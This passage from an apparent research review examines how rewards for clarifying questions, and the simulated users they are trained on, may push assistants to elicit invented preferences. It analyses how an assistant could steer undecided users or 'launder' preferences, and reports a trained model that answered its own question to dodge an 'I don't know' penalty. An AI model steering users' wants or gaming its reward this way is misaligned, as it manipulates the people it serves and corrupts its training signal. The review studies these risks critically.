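The task itself probably discouraged the agent from not asking questions. On vague software requests, an agent that couldn't ask questions scored 44.1, compared with 64.5 when the missing details were available. Training raised the share of vague requests on which the agent asked something from 50% to 100%, and the agent still rarely asked when the request was precise. This is good evidence that a penalty on "I don't know" doesn't necessarily teach an assistant to stop asking. The result may not apply to choosing a hotel, where a bad guess doesn't fail an automatic test.

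### People with the brief in front of them

Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software problems with three agents: PPP's, the model it was trained from, and GPT-5. Each agent handled the same 100 tasks. The participants rated PPP's agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. PPP's agent solved 71% of the problems to GPT-5's 85%, so its questions and manner probably partly made up for its weaker programming.

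PPP's agent asked a question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants judged the number of questions about right 79% of the time. They often complained that the other agents asked too few. But PPP's agent also asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's inaccurate estimates of how much effort real people would need to answer questions.

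Some participants found the questions too general, too numerous or repetitive. Others reported that the agent went in circles when they couldn't provide the details it asked for. An assistant might similarly keep asking the Lisbon traveller about neighbourhoods after she said she didn't know any. One possible reason is that the agent had few chances to learn what to do after "I don't know", because by the end of the preliminary runs with the full reward, it asked unhelpful questions less than once in ten sessions.

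The study provides some evidence that training on a simulator can help real people, but little evidence about invented preferences. Participants could see the full description of the problem and the accepted fix, so they were in much the same position as the simulator, as were the people in Pranav M R and colleagues' study, who had the photograph in view. Any answer they made up would have been about a bug with a known solution, and probably not about something they had yet to decide.

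### Paying for what the reply adds

Other developers have tried rewards that don't put a fixed price on "I don't know". CIGAsk, the system in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses a second language model, which doesn't change during training, to measure how much each reply helps. The reward for a question depends on:

gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

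Suppose a user asks for a company's tax figure without giving the year, and the second model gives the right figure a probability of 0.2. If the agent asks for the year and the reply raises this to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Training multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the question receives a reward of 0.42. If the user replies "I don't know" and the probability stays at 0.2, the question receives no reward and no direct penalty, although training still favours questions that received more reward in other attempts.

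CIGAsk also rewards the decision to ask. It adds 0.3 if the agent asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if the agent answers an ambiguous request without asking or asks about a clear one. Unlike PPP, it explicitly penalizes failing to ask, but it can do so only because people had already labelled which requests were ambiguous.

With both parts of the reward, the larger of the two trained models asked for clarification for 87% of ambiguous financial questions and 26% of clear ones. When the researchers removed the part for deciding to ask, the model did so for only 17% of the ambiguous ones, and its questions failed about twice as often. In one common failure, the model wrote a question and then supplied a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user. This avoided an "I don't know" reply but gave the model no useful information.

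The reward also depends on the simulator giving true answers. When the researchers used a much smaller model as the simulator, the agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions, and its answers after asking were much worse. In eight checked conversations, the small simulator's reply matched the brief only once. For example, when the agent asked which period it meant, the simulator answered "Fiscal Year 2019", but the period in the brief was the first to second quarter.

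These answers were substantive but had no basis, and they lowered the reward because the researchers knew the right answer. PPP's penalty on "I don't know" would not have caught them, though its task score might have. A developer working with the Lisbon traveller has no correct neighbourhood to compare her answer with.

### Rewarding questions about hidden wishes

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained an assistant to question people before a research agent spends half an hour writing a report. The simulator has a list of things the user wants from the report, and a question earns more the closer it is to something on the list. A good question might earn 2.8 points. The first irrelevant question carries no penalty, but the second brings the reward down to about −1, and the first repeated question brings it down to about −3.

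The penalties made the agent respond better to the simulated user. In conversations of nine questions, 36% of its questions matched something on the list, compared with 13% when Luo and colleagues removed the penalties. When the simulator said that a subject wasn't important, the fully trained agent was more likely to try another, which is a better response to "I don't care" than asking about the same one again.

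Luo and colleagues created some of the simulated wishes by having a language model rewrite the criteria for grading the reports as first-person requests, imitating "a user who knows what they want". These requests give the simulated user a definite preference on graded points that a real user might never have considered, such as whether a report on AI in consulting should compare firms' competitive positions.

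Learning to ask about such things could still help. A question that mentions competitive positions may remind the user of something she would value, and she may then decide she wants it. The experiment would treat this constructed preference as one she already had. Luo and colleagues also tested the assistant on tasks paired with profiles of real users. With one research agent, the assistant raised the reports' score for fitting the user from 5.7 to 6.2, a modest gain that doesn't depend on grading criteria rewritten as wishes.

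The assistant's instructions also tell it to offer two or three choices with every question, but they don't mention a choice for people with no preference. This suits a simulated user with a list of wishes. Real users with no preference would be like survey respondents who aren't given a no-opinion option, and some would pick whichever choice sounded sensible.

Luo and colleagues compared their assistant with one trained by an earlier method, CollabLLM. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, CollabLLM simulates how a conversation might continue and rewards task performance, efficiency and engagement. The CollabLLM assistant matched the hidden wishes with 18% of its questions, though its competitors designed the test. Rewarding engagement may make conversations livelier than penalising "I don't know" does, but engagement is weak evidence of a preference. A traveller can chat happily about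 two neighbourhoods and still choose one for no reason.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) grades each question before anyone replies. Another language model scores it on whether it is relevant, specific, clear and likely to move the task forward. The agent gets no reward for completing the task, but its success rate on simulated bookings still rose from 26% to 46%. A sensible question about flight times scores just as well if the traveller turns out not to care. However, a sensible-looking question whose answer changes nothing also scores just as well, and the score can't show whether real users would understand the question or feel pushed by it.

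### Rewards from what users say next

Developers could also use users' reactions to judge whether a conversation is going well. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) scores the user's next message by looking for certain words. "Incorrect" or "redo" lowers the score by 1, and "thanks" or "continue" can raise it by up to 1. The score changes which of the user's saved preferences the assistant brings up in later conversations, but it doesn't change the language model itself.

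In tests with simulated users on maths and programming tasks, an assistant trained this way completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative and required less effort from the user. These users had fixed preferences and enforced them, so they would complain if the assistant acted on a preference they didn't have. A traveller who said "Sure, thanks" when offered the old quarter might not complain. Her thanks would count in favour of whatever the assistant had just done, even if she was only being polite.

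The system is also likely to make mistakes when deciding what counts as a preference. The small model that extracts preferences from conversations found 97.5% of the preferences in a set of labelled examples, but only 37.7% of those it extracted were correct. Hao and colleagues accept this because later steps filter out irrelevant preferences. Those steps would be less likely to remove "prefers historic neighbourhoods", which would be relevant to every later trip even if the traveller had only agreed to a suggestion.

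In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 238,636 user replies from real ChatGPT conversations. It classified 14% as criticism, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. An assistant that learned only from open praise and complaints would therefore learn nothing from most replies.

To solve this, they trained simulated users to privately rate each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 5 before replying. These ratings worked about as well for training as those from a separate judge, and needed less than half the computing. However, the simulators learned from ratings that a language model had inferred from what people wrote, so those ratings reflect how satisfied a user appeared to be. Someone who had just made up a preference and was pleased to have the question settled could appear very satisfied.

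### Why a fixed brief hides invented answers

Suppose developers train a trip planner on 100 simulated travellers. The instructions for 80 of them name a neighbourhood, and the other 20 don't. If the assistant asks which neighbourhood the user wants, it gets 80 answers and 20 "I don't know" replies. If it asks "Shall I book the old quarter?", simulators that follow their instructions will say yes or correct it in 80 cases and still say "I don't know" in the other 20. Suggesting an answer doesn't reduce the number of no-opinion replies, because these simulators don't accept a suggestion just to be agreeable.

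The results can be quite different with people. In the earlier example, Assistant 2 suggested a neighbourhood and got answers from 16 of the 20 users who had no preference. A simulator with a fixed brief can't reproduce this, so neither training nor testing on it would reveal that the assistant was prompting empty answers. A retest wouldn't help, because the simulator would give the same reply from the same brief.

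If pressure never gets an extra answer from the simulator, training doesn't directly reward the assistant for applying it, so PPP's experiments are no evidence that a penalty teaches manipulation. But the training doesn't discourage pressure either. The assistant might start suggesting answers because a correct guess gets a quick yes, and then keep doing so with people who say yes more easily. If developers then trained it with the same penalty on real users' replies, it would start to earn more reward for getting yeses that don't reflect what users want.

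Designers also choose how a simulator replies when its brief has no answer. PPP's simulator says "I don't know", and the one in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* says the question is irrelevant. In *ABISS* (2026), which tests systems that turn questions into database searches, the simulator says it has no preference. A person would mean something different by each of these replies.

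In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulator replies "irrelevant" unless the agent asks for what the designers expected. A useful question that the designers hadn't thought of gets the same reply as a pointless one. Penalizing that reply would train the agent to guess which questions the designers expected, even when others would help a real user more.

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses more varied simulated users. Some give vague or indecisive answers, some wander off the subject, and some refuse to answer and tell the assistant to go ahead. The benchmark generally treats vague answers as a reason to ask again and a refusal as permission to proceed. This is closer to how a considerate assistant should treat the Lisbon traveller, who needs more help with neighbourhoods but doesn't care when she flies. But the designers still decide which users are indecisive, so the assistant can't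 talk a user into a preference that would then have to be checked.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which has the same two lead authors as PPP, tested how closely simulators resemble people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same airline and shop customers with the same assistant. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were scored against one another.

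The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, rarely showed real uncertainty, and changed course without objecting when the assistant made a mistake. This made the assistant's job easier, and it succeeded more often with simulators than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. The simulators also rated the conversations more favourably than people did, so an assistant that asked poor questions could still get good results and high ratings.

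The gap may be larger for users who haven't decided what they want. Like the simulators, the people in this study played customers from written instructions. They could be unsure how to express a request, but they didn't have to work out whether they wanted the flight. If simulators show too little uncertainty even compared with people who know their goal, they are a poor substitute for someone who has never heard of the neighbourhoods.

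*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also compares simulated users with people. The simulated users included polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Asking the simulators to be less polite made some of their results more realistic. But polite wording doesn't show that a simulator agrees out of politeness, because it can thank the assistant in every message and still reject any suggestion that contradicts its brief.

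In real conversations, people often let an assistant's mistakes pass. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took conversations in which ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had a GPT-based simulator write the next message. When ChatGPT had endorsed a position judged to be wrong, the simulator disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for the real users who replied. When ChatGPT had wrongly challenged the user, the simulator disputed the challenge 49% of the time, compared with 24% for real users.

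That simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. People reacted more to whether the assistant agreed with them, pushing back in 20.5% of cases after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The simulator pushed back in 27.1% of cases either way. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude showed a gap close to that of people, so the lack of a gap isn't a fixed property of language models. Huang recommends measuring the gap for each simulator.

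If people respond similarly to wrong suggestions about their own tastes, some simulators would correct an assistant several times as often as its users would. An assistant that suggests neighbourhoods would then seem safe in testing, because the simulator would object to the bad suggestions. However, Huang's conversations were about positions that could be judged right or wrong, and people may be quicker to object when a suggestion concerns their own holiday.

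Developers can make simulators sound more human by training them on real conversations, but these simulators tend to drift from the goals they were given. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained to do both. The paper counts a conversation as valid if it sounds natural, ends properly and conveys at least 80% of the user's goals. The simulator met this standard in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one.

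Even this standard of realism assumes that users have goals to convey. A simulated traveller who never made up her mind about a detail in the brief would count against the simulator, although plenty of real travellers do the same. DiscoverLLM and CoPref study such users by simulating people whose preferences are still forming when the conversation starts.

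## Studies of users whose preferences are still forming

People facing an unfamiliar choice often work out what they want as they go. The Lisbon traveller may have no view on neighbourhoods at first, then form a sensible one after looking at a map and some photographs. If an assistant showed her the photographs, it helped her form a preference, so her converted answer is neither a preference she already had nor an empty answer. Psychologists have long argued about how much of a preference exists before anyone asks for it.

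### What people have before they choose

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic repeats a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks many preferences are like the third umpire's calls, because people construct them as they answer.

His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank two things one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. On average, both are worth the same:

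(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, whereas people choosing focus more on their chances of winning. Similarly, an assistant that asks a traveller which of two hotels she prefers and one that asks what she would pay for each could get opposite rankings, even if she answers both honestly.

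Economists tried to eliminate the reversals with higher stakes and clearer instructions, but mostly failed. Two teams succeeded in experimental markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and faced heavy penalties for inconsistency. People can apparently learn to answer consistently, but someone choosing a neighbourhood for a four-day stay is unlikely to have had that much practice.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that even the starting point of a valuation can be arbitrary. They had people consider a random price for a product, sometimes taken from the person's social security number, and people who had considered a high number valued the product more. These people's later valuations were consistent with their first, so they offered more for better products. Anyone who saw only the later valuations would think they came from stable preferences.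 Similarly, if an assistant asks a traveller about hotels at 200 euros a night, she might set her budget too high and then compare hotels sensibly within it.

Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and note that the early ones found strong, consistent effects while later ones found weaker, less consistent ones. Some apparent failures to replicate the effect may not be failures, since Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of one well-known failed replication were entirely consistent with the original. A developer should expect a suggested price to change some people's answers, but can't assume the change will be large.

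The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson replied that research on constructed preferences had gone too far. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which exist before anyone tests them and can lie dormant until people encounter something that suits them. His example was a pillow he liked immediately. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree with him, but prefer the term "dispositions". A child who has never tasted chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet things, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli when she first tries both. The day before, she could honestly have answered "I don't know", yet the person who fed her had little influence on the preference she states after tasting them.

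Kivetz and colleagues describe a model by Amos Tversky and Simonson that allows for both kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

V is how attractive option x seems when a person sees it among the set of options S. It combines v, which doesn't depend on the other options, with g, which does, and θ is the weight given to g. Suppose the traveller's v is 5 for the old quarter and 6 for the riverside, and that showing the old quarter beside a shabbier district gives it a g of 2. She chooses the old quarter by 7 to 6 if θ is 1, but the riverside by 6 to 5.5 if θ is 0.25.

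A single choice doesn't reveal θ, and Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is hard to test whether a particular decision came from an inherent or a constructed preference. They ask whether Simonson's pillow awakened a dormant preference or the shop had simply displayed the pillow well. Another reply to Simonson, *Preference construction and preference stability*, objects that the word "inherent" is unclear and that constructed preferences can be stable too. The more practical question for an assistant's developers is how much people's choices change with the presentation, which they can measure by varying the presentation at random.

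### Helping and steering

If every way of asking has some influence, an assistant that talks to undecided people can't avoid shaping what they come to want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept this and try to define which kinds of influence are acceptable. They want people's preferences to develop in ways those people endorse on reflection, to rest on accurate beliefs, and to stay within set limits on how far manipulation can move them. They also note that shaping preferences is often the purpose of an institution, as when schools teach fairness or health services discourage smoking.

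Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine, drawing on the philosopher MacLean. Under the usual idea of informed consent, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient decides by her own values. But a patient facing an unfamiliar operation may form her preference from the way the doctor describes it. MacLean concludes that the doctor is helping to construct the preference and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. This takes a longer and more involved conversation than doctors usually have, and he offers no simple rule for it.

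When an assistant helps users work out what they want, their final choices should depend on their own needs and tastes. For example, a traveller with a bad knee and a traveller who loves old buildings should tend to end up in different neighbourhoods. Now suppose the assistant earns commission on hotels in the old quarter, and the traveller with the bad knee decides to stay there. If she would have chosen the riverside had the commission been there, the assistant has steered her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the long-run version of this "preference laundering", where a system shapes what its users want to suit its own aims and then appears to be serving them.

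If an assistant is penalized for no-opinion replies, it benefits when a user who is choosing where to live names any neighbourhood, so it has an incentive to steer her toward the one she will accept most readily. This incentive is less obvious than a commercial one, and a check for commercial bias wouldn't detect it. A better check would include users who are content with any area, since most of them should still feel that way after talking to an assistant that is only helping.

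Well-intentioned instructions don't remove an assistant's influence either. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to act as a thinking partner, support the person's reasoning and leave the recommendation to them. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities among values towards a more personal focus. "Steering" may be the wrong word for this, since nobody chose the direction, including the participants.

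An assistant can limit its influence on users' preferences by showing them what they can choose and letting them choose it. *DimSteer* (2026) presents a writing tool with adjustable controls for the ways a draft could vary, such as how direct or warm it is. A writer who would never have thought to ask for a less deferential email may realise from the controls that she wants one. A travel version might show one scale from quiet to lively and another from flat to steep. The traveller would set the scales, though the designers would still decide which ones to show.

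### Training an assistant to help users discover what they want

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, trained assistants on simulated users who can't yet say what they want. In their example, a user asks for an essay with a unique tone but can't explain which tone. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, she realises she wants something personal but restrained.

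To create a simulated user, Kim and colleagues start from a finished work, such as a short story. A language model lists the requirements the story meets, which they call intents, then rewrites them in increasingly vague terms and arranges them into trees. One branch might run from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". The simulated user starts the conversation having discovered only a few vague intents near the top, and it can voice an intent only after discovering it.

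If the assistant asks what kind of pet the story should have, this user can't answer. It discovers that it wants a cat if the assistant writes a draft with a cat or asks about cats directly. A near miss, such as a draft with a dog, adds to a running score. Once the score passes a random threshold, the intent moves one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. The user can't discover an intent until it has discovered the one above it.

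The reward for each of the assistant's messages is:

R = newly discovered intents − min(λ × excess length, 1)

Excess length is the amount by which the message exceeds a set limit, and λ sets how heavily it is penalized. If the assistant offers three story openings that reveal two new intents, and the message is long enough to lose 0.4, R is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A short question about tone that gets "I'm not sure" earns 0 because the reply reveals no new intent. Unlike PPP, this system doesn't subtract anything for such a reply.

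The table shows the results for one of the two models they trained. Each score is the percentage of intents that a model discovered within five turns, excluding intents that every tested model discovered and those that none did.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Original, told to help users discover intents | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
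| After all stages of training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Training helped the other model, Llama, with stories and drawings but not with articles. Simply telling Llama to help users discover their intents made it worse at all three, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer. CollabLLM had the same problem. The original Qwen model tended to keep revising a single draft, while the fully trained one switched between offering alternatives and developing one of them. The training also helped with tasks it hadn't covered, including travel plans. These results are decent support for the claim that undecided users need something to react to, although the simulator was built on that claim.

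Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with either the trained assistant or one of the two untrained versions. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the original with instructions. If the groups were the same size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between the trained assistant and the original. People also tended to spend less time with the trained assistant. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or standardised.

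Feeling understood doesn't show where a preference came from. A writer could say the assistant "knew my needs" whether they had always leaned towards restrained prose or adopted it because the assistant offered a good example. Kim and colleagues found a real change of mind in only 4 of the 75 conversations, which fits their assumption that people keep the intents they discover. But the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, and nobody asked the writers a week later whether they still liked what they had chosen.

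The more important limit is in the design. Kim and colleagues "model discovery rather than construction", so the assistant can reveal only what the simulated user was already disposed to want. They acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction at all, which would give the assistant more influence over what those users end up wanting.

Suppose a simulated traveller's tree leads from "somewhere with character" to "the old quarter". An assistant that keeps praising the riverside earns nothing, however persuasive it is, because no branch leads there. A fair comparison that includes the old quarter earns a point, but so does asking "The old quarter, then?" The simulator therefore protects the user from steering, but it rewards a leading question as much as an explanation. A real traveller has no such tree, so the praise for the riverside might well have worked. If developers rewarded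 an assistant for each new preference that real users voiced, both the comparison and the praise would earn the point.

Simulators that improvise have a different fault, which is that they can invent preferences they weren't given. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could uncover fixed, hidden preferences. In one example, the simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai, and its only preference was to avoid spicy food. When one assistant asked about cuisines, the user replied that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food. When another asked which regions of India interested it, the user named Maharashtra and said it was excited about the region's vegetarian and seafood dishes.

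None of this was in the brief. The simulated user made it up in response to the assistant's questions, which is very like giving converted answers. The judge checked only whether the final recommendations respected the hidden preference, so the invented answers mattered only because they delayed the useful question.

### Preferences that need an example or an explanation

Kim and colleagues' assistant can make progress with either a question or a draft, as long as it touches the right intent. In CoPref, the model of users that Saracay and colleagues propose, each preference requires a particular kind of help, based on a distinction from the economics of information. Shoppers can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For others, such as whether they like sequins, they have to see examples. For a third group, such as the choice between two similar fabrics,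 they need someone to explain the difference. The features in each group vary from person to person.

CoShop tests assistants on simulated shoppers whose preferences are still forming, with 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Saracay and colleagues chose as each shopper's target a product that a real person had bought or rated highly. On average, a clothes shopper starts with preferences on 4 of the target's roughly 37 features. The assistant has up to five turns to talk to the shopper, then searches the catalogue and recommends five products. The shopper picks one using only the preferences formed by then, and the assistant and shopper succeed if that product is the target.

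Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the shopper. The best result by any of the five models was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes, and none got above 20% on books. Part of the difficulty is that shoppers can't always answer questions about their preferences. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% across the three kinds of product when shoppers could answer any such question, and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some preferences.

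All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked, even though their instructions summarised the theory. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

Shoppers who had learned too little also failed to recognise the right product when they saw it. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. When Saracay and colleagues replaced another model's descriptions of its examples with full catalogue entries, shoppers formed 61% of their possible preferences instead of 44%, and success rose from 36% to 46%. Real shoppers might not read that much, but the result suggests better descriptions could help more than extra questions.

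CoShop has no indifferent shoppers. If the target garment has a yoke panel, a strip of fabric across the shoulders, the shopper is treated as having a preference about yoke panels that the right explanation will bring out. The person who bought the garment may never have noticed the panel. An assistant trained on these shoppers would learn to keep explaining until it got a preference on every feature, even though many real users would rather say they don't mind. Slanting an explanation also can't change what the shopper ends up wanting, which is always whatever the target has. Saracay and colleagues also assume that one good example or explanation is enough and that shoppers never change their minds.

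The sweater-shopping study checked the model of users with 25 people. Each person considered ten features and could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% used all three kinds of response. This is good evidence that ordinary shoppers can't answer every question without help. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing the examples they had asked for, and in 75% of cases after an explanation.

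Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as "unlocked" when the person wrote a non-empty answer, but the dispute is over whether such an answer reflects an opinion. Someone who looked at four necklines and had no preference could write "round" to get to the next screen, and would count the same as someone who had discovered that she disliked high collars.

Asking again may account for much of the effect. In the Dutch survey about embryo research, a friendly follow-up with no new information removed most no-opinion replies. The two studies are too different to compare directly. However, the sweater study had no group that saw the question twice without examples or explanations, so it can't show how much these added. A stronger version would give some people a useful explanation and others an irrelevant one, then check whether the first group chose sweaters that better matched their answers.

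### Preferences that bend or change

*ACCORD* (2026) describes a test in which simulated shoppers and travellers have some preferences they will give up with little loss, some that no available option satisfies, and some that form only when the assistant mentions a particular detail. One shopper wants strawberry protein powder but will settle for vanilla. A traveller wants an upgrade to business class for under $150 and will pay up to $200, but reveals the higher limit only after the assistant says it can't find one for under $150.

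The score for an outcome is the average satisfaction across all the user's preferences. If a traveller has four, and the assistant meets three but misses a flexible one that leaves her 0.7 satisfied, the score is:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.925

A score like this is closer to how people feel about morning and afternoon flights than a brief that treats every preference as a requirement. It also makes it useful to learn that a user is flexible, because the assistant can give up the airline she only mildly prefers to get the direct flight she insists on. At the extreme, a traveller who doesn't care would be fully satisfied either way, though none of the flexible preferences in the travel tasks went that far.

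Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models, but it satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of the shopping tasks and about a fifth of the travel tasks. In shopping, all the models did worst on preferences that the assistant had to trigger, and Claude satisfied these only 23% of the time. In travel, some models did slightly worse on the preferences that called for a compromise. Telling the models to think before each step about what they didn't know made little consistent difference.

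Like other scripted users, the simulated traveller cannot be persuaded to spend more than 200 dollars, whereas an assistant might persuade a real traveller to pay 250.

People also change their minds between conversations, so the preferences an assistant has stored can become outdated. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models detect such changes over a long history. GPT-6 Astra identified the current preference 28.5% of the time and chose the outdated one 29.5% of the time. When the researchers shortened the history and stated the change outright, it was right 49% of the time. Gemini 4 scored 63.5% and 69% in the same two conditions. If an assistant has recorded that the traveller prefers historic neighbourhoods, it may keep relying on that record after a week of climbing hills has changed her mind.

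### Testing whether a preference is well formed

A developer who accepts that assistants help to form preferences still needs a way to tell good preferences from bad. One approach is to balance the information. After the traveller chooses the old quarter, the assistant could describe its main drawbacks and the best reasons to stay by the river, then see whether she changes her mind. Someone who was only being agreeable will probably agree with the new case too. But somebody has to decide what counts as balanced, and a thorough account of both areas is a lot to read for a four-night stay. Developers could give the full account to a sample of users, and give everyone else whichever shorter version leads to the most similar choices.

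Stability is hard to interpret because preferences can shift while a person is choosing and then shift back. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine choosing between two jobs. One had a short commute and a private office, and the other had better pay and more holiday. The students rated these features before they saw the offers, when they chose, and a week later. By the time they chose, they rated the good features of their preferred job more highly and minded its bad ones less. A week later, their ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment with 82 students, the ratings returned in less than 15 minutes.

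The weights participants gave to the features followed a slightly different pattern. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance of the chosen job's bad features fell from 5.7 to 4.6 during the decision and was still only 4.75 a week later. Part of the shift may therefore have lasted, although the sample is small.

People apparently shift their preferences to make a hard choice easier, and most of those preferences later return to where they were. If the traveller says she adores steep streets just after choosing the old quarter, the assistant shouldn't plan next year's trip around that. But her choice of neighbourhood may still have been sound. Simon and colleagues retested the ratings of the features, not the choice, and someone who weighed the same things again from the same starting point could easily reach the same decision. A retest should therefore cover the choice and the reasons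 for it separately.

The choice-blindness experiments showed that passing a retest is no guarantee either. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until a person makes a first decision, after which they become "imprinted" and largely fixed. This may still be consistent with the experiment with the jobs, because a traveller can forget why she liked the old quarter and still remember that she stays there.

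Satisfaction with the trip seems a better test, since the trip is what she wanted help with, but people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it is for many people who first say "I don't know". *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* suggests that people may not reliably know even whether they are enjoying a familiar experience. A traveller's rating also covers only the hotel she stayed in, so if she gives it 8 out of 10, she might still have given the other one 9.

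Comparing groups partly solves this problem. Developers could randomly assign some undecided users to an assistant that explains the neighbourhoods fairly and others to one that suggests a neighbourhood and waits for a yes. People in both groups will come to like what they chose, but this effect cancels out in a comparison of average satisfaction if it is about equally strong in each group. If the explanation raised the average from 8.0 to 8.4 and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 220 people in each group. If the groups turned out equally happy, the fair explanation might still be worth giving for other reasons, but the developers could not say that it had helped people choose a place they liked better.

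## Experiments with real people and records from deployed assistants

Researchers have compared the opinions of people who see an AI suggestion on a public issue with those of people who don't. They have done this with writing tools that finish people's sentences and with search pages that show an AI-written summary.

### Suggestions in writing tools and search results

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a 2026 experiment, led by researchers at Cornell University, in which people answered survey questions on contested issues such as the death penalty. Some saw an autocomplete suggestion that the researchers had slanted towards one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side. They tended not to notice the slant or the change in their views. Warning them about the slant, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

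Attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Suppose a trip planner suggests "I'd like to stay in the old quarter" while the Lisbon traveller is typing, and she deletes it and writes "somewhere with old buildings". The transcript contains only her own words, so a developer who counted accepted suggestions would conclude that this one didn't affect her. To find the effect, they would have to compare everyone who saw the suggestion with everyone who didn't.

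Scientific American doesn't report how large the shift was or whether it lasted. An experiment with thousands of people can detect a change too small to affect anyone's decisions, and an opinion that shifts during a survey may soon shift back, as the students' ratings of job features did within 15 minutes. But most adults have heard arguments about the death penalty for years. A suggestion could have more effect on a traveller who knows nothing about Lisbon, because she has fewer thoughts of her own to weigh against it.

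*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,004 people. Participants looked at mock pages of search results on publicly debated issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position than those who didn't.

Some of this may be ordinary learning, since a person who reads about a health risk and becomes more cautious has a reason for her new view. But the summary also shifted attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, though it didn't shift intentions or policy support any more there. Moving the summary up the page added no information about the issue, but more people may have read it there.

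An assistant can also steer people who accept only ideas they agree with, because it determines which ideas they see. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes this in people who wrote with an assistant that had been given an opinion. The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal, and that the persuasive effects may depend on the assistant having an opinion.

A trip planner that praised only the old quarter could influence the traveller in the same way. Asking her whether she'd enjoy each attraction wouldn't reveal the problem, because she would correctly say yes each time.

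### Changing how people express a preference

Developers who train AI on people's choices have to assume a preference model, which is a description of how people choose. If the model is wrong, the AI learns the wrong lesson from those choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to solve this problem by getting people to choose as the model predicts, without changing what they prefer.

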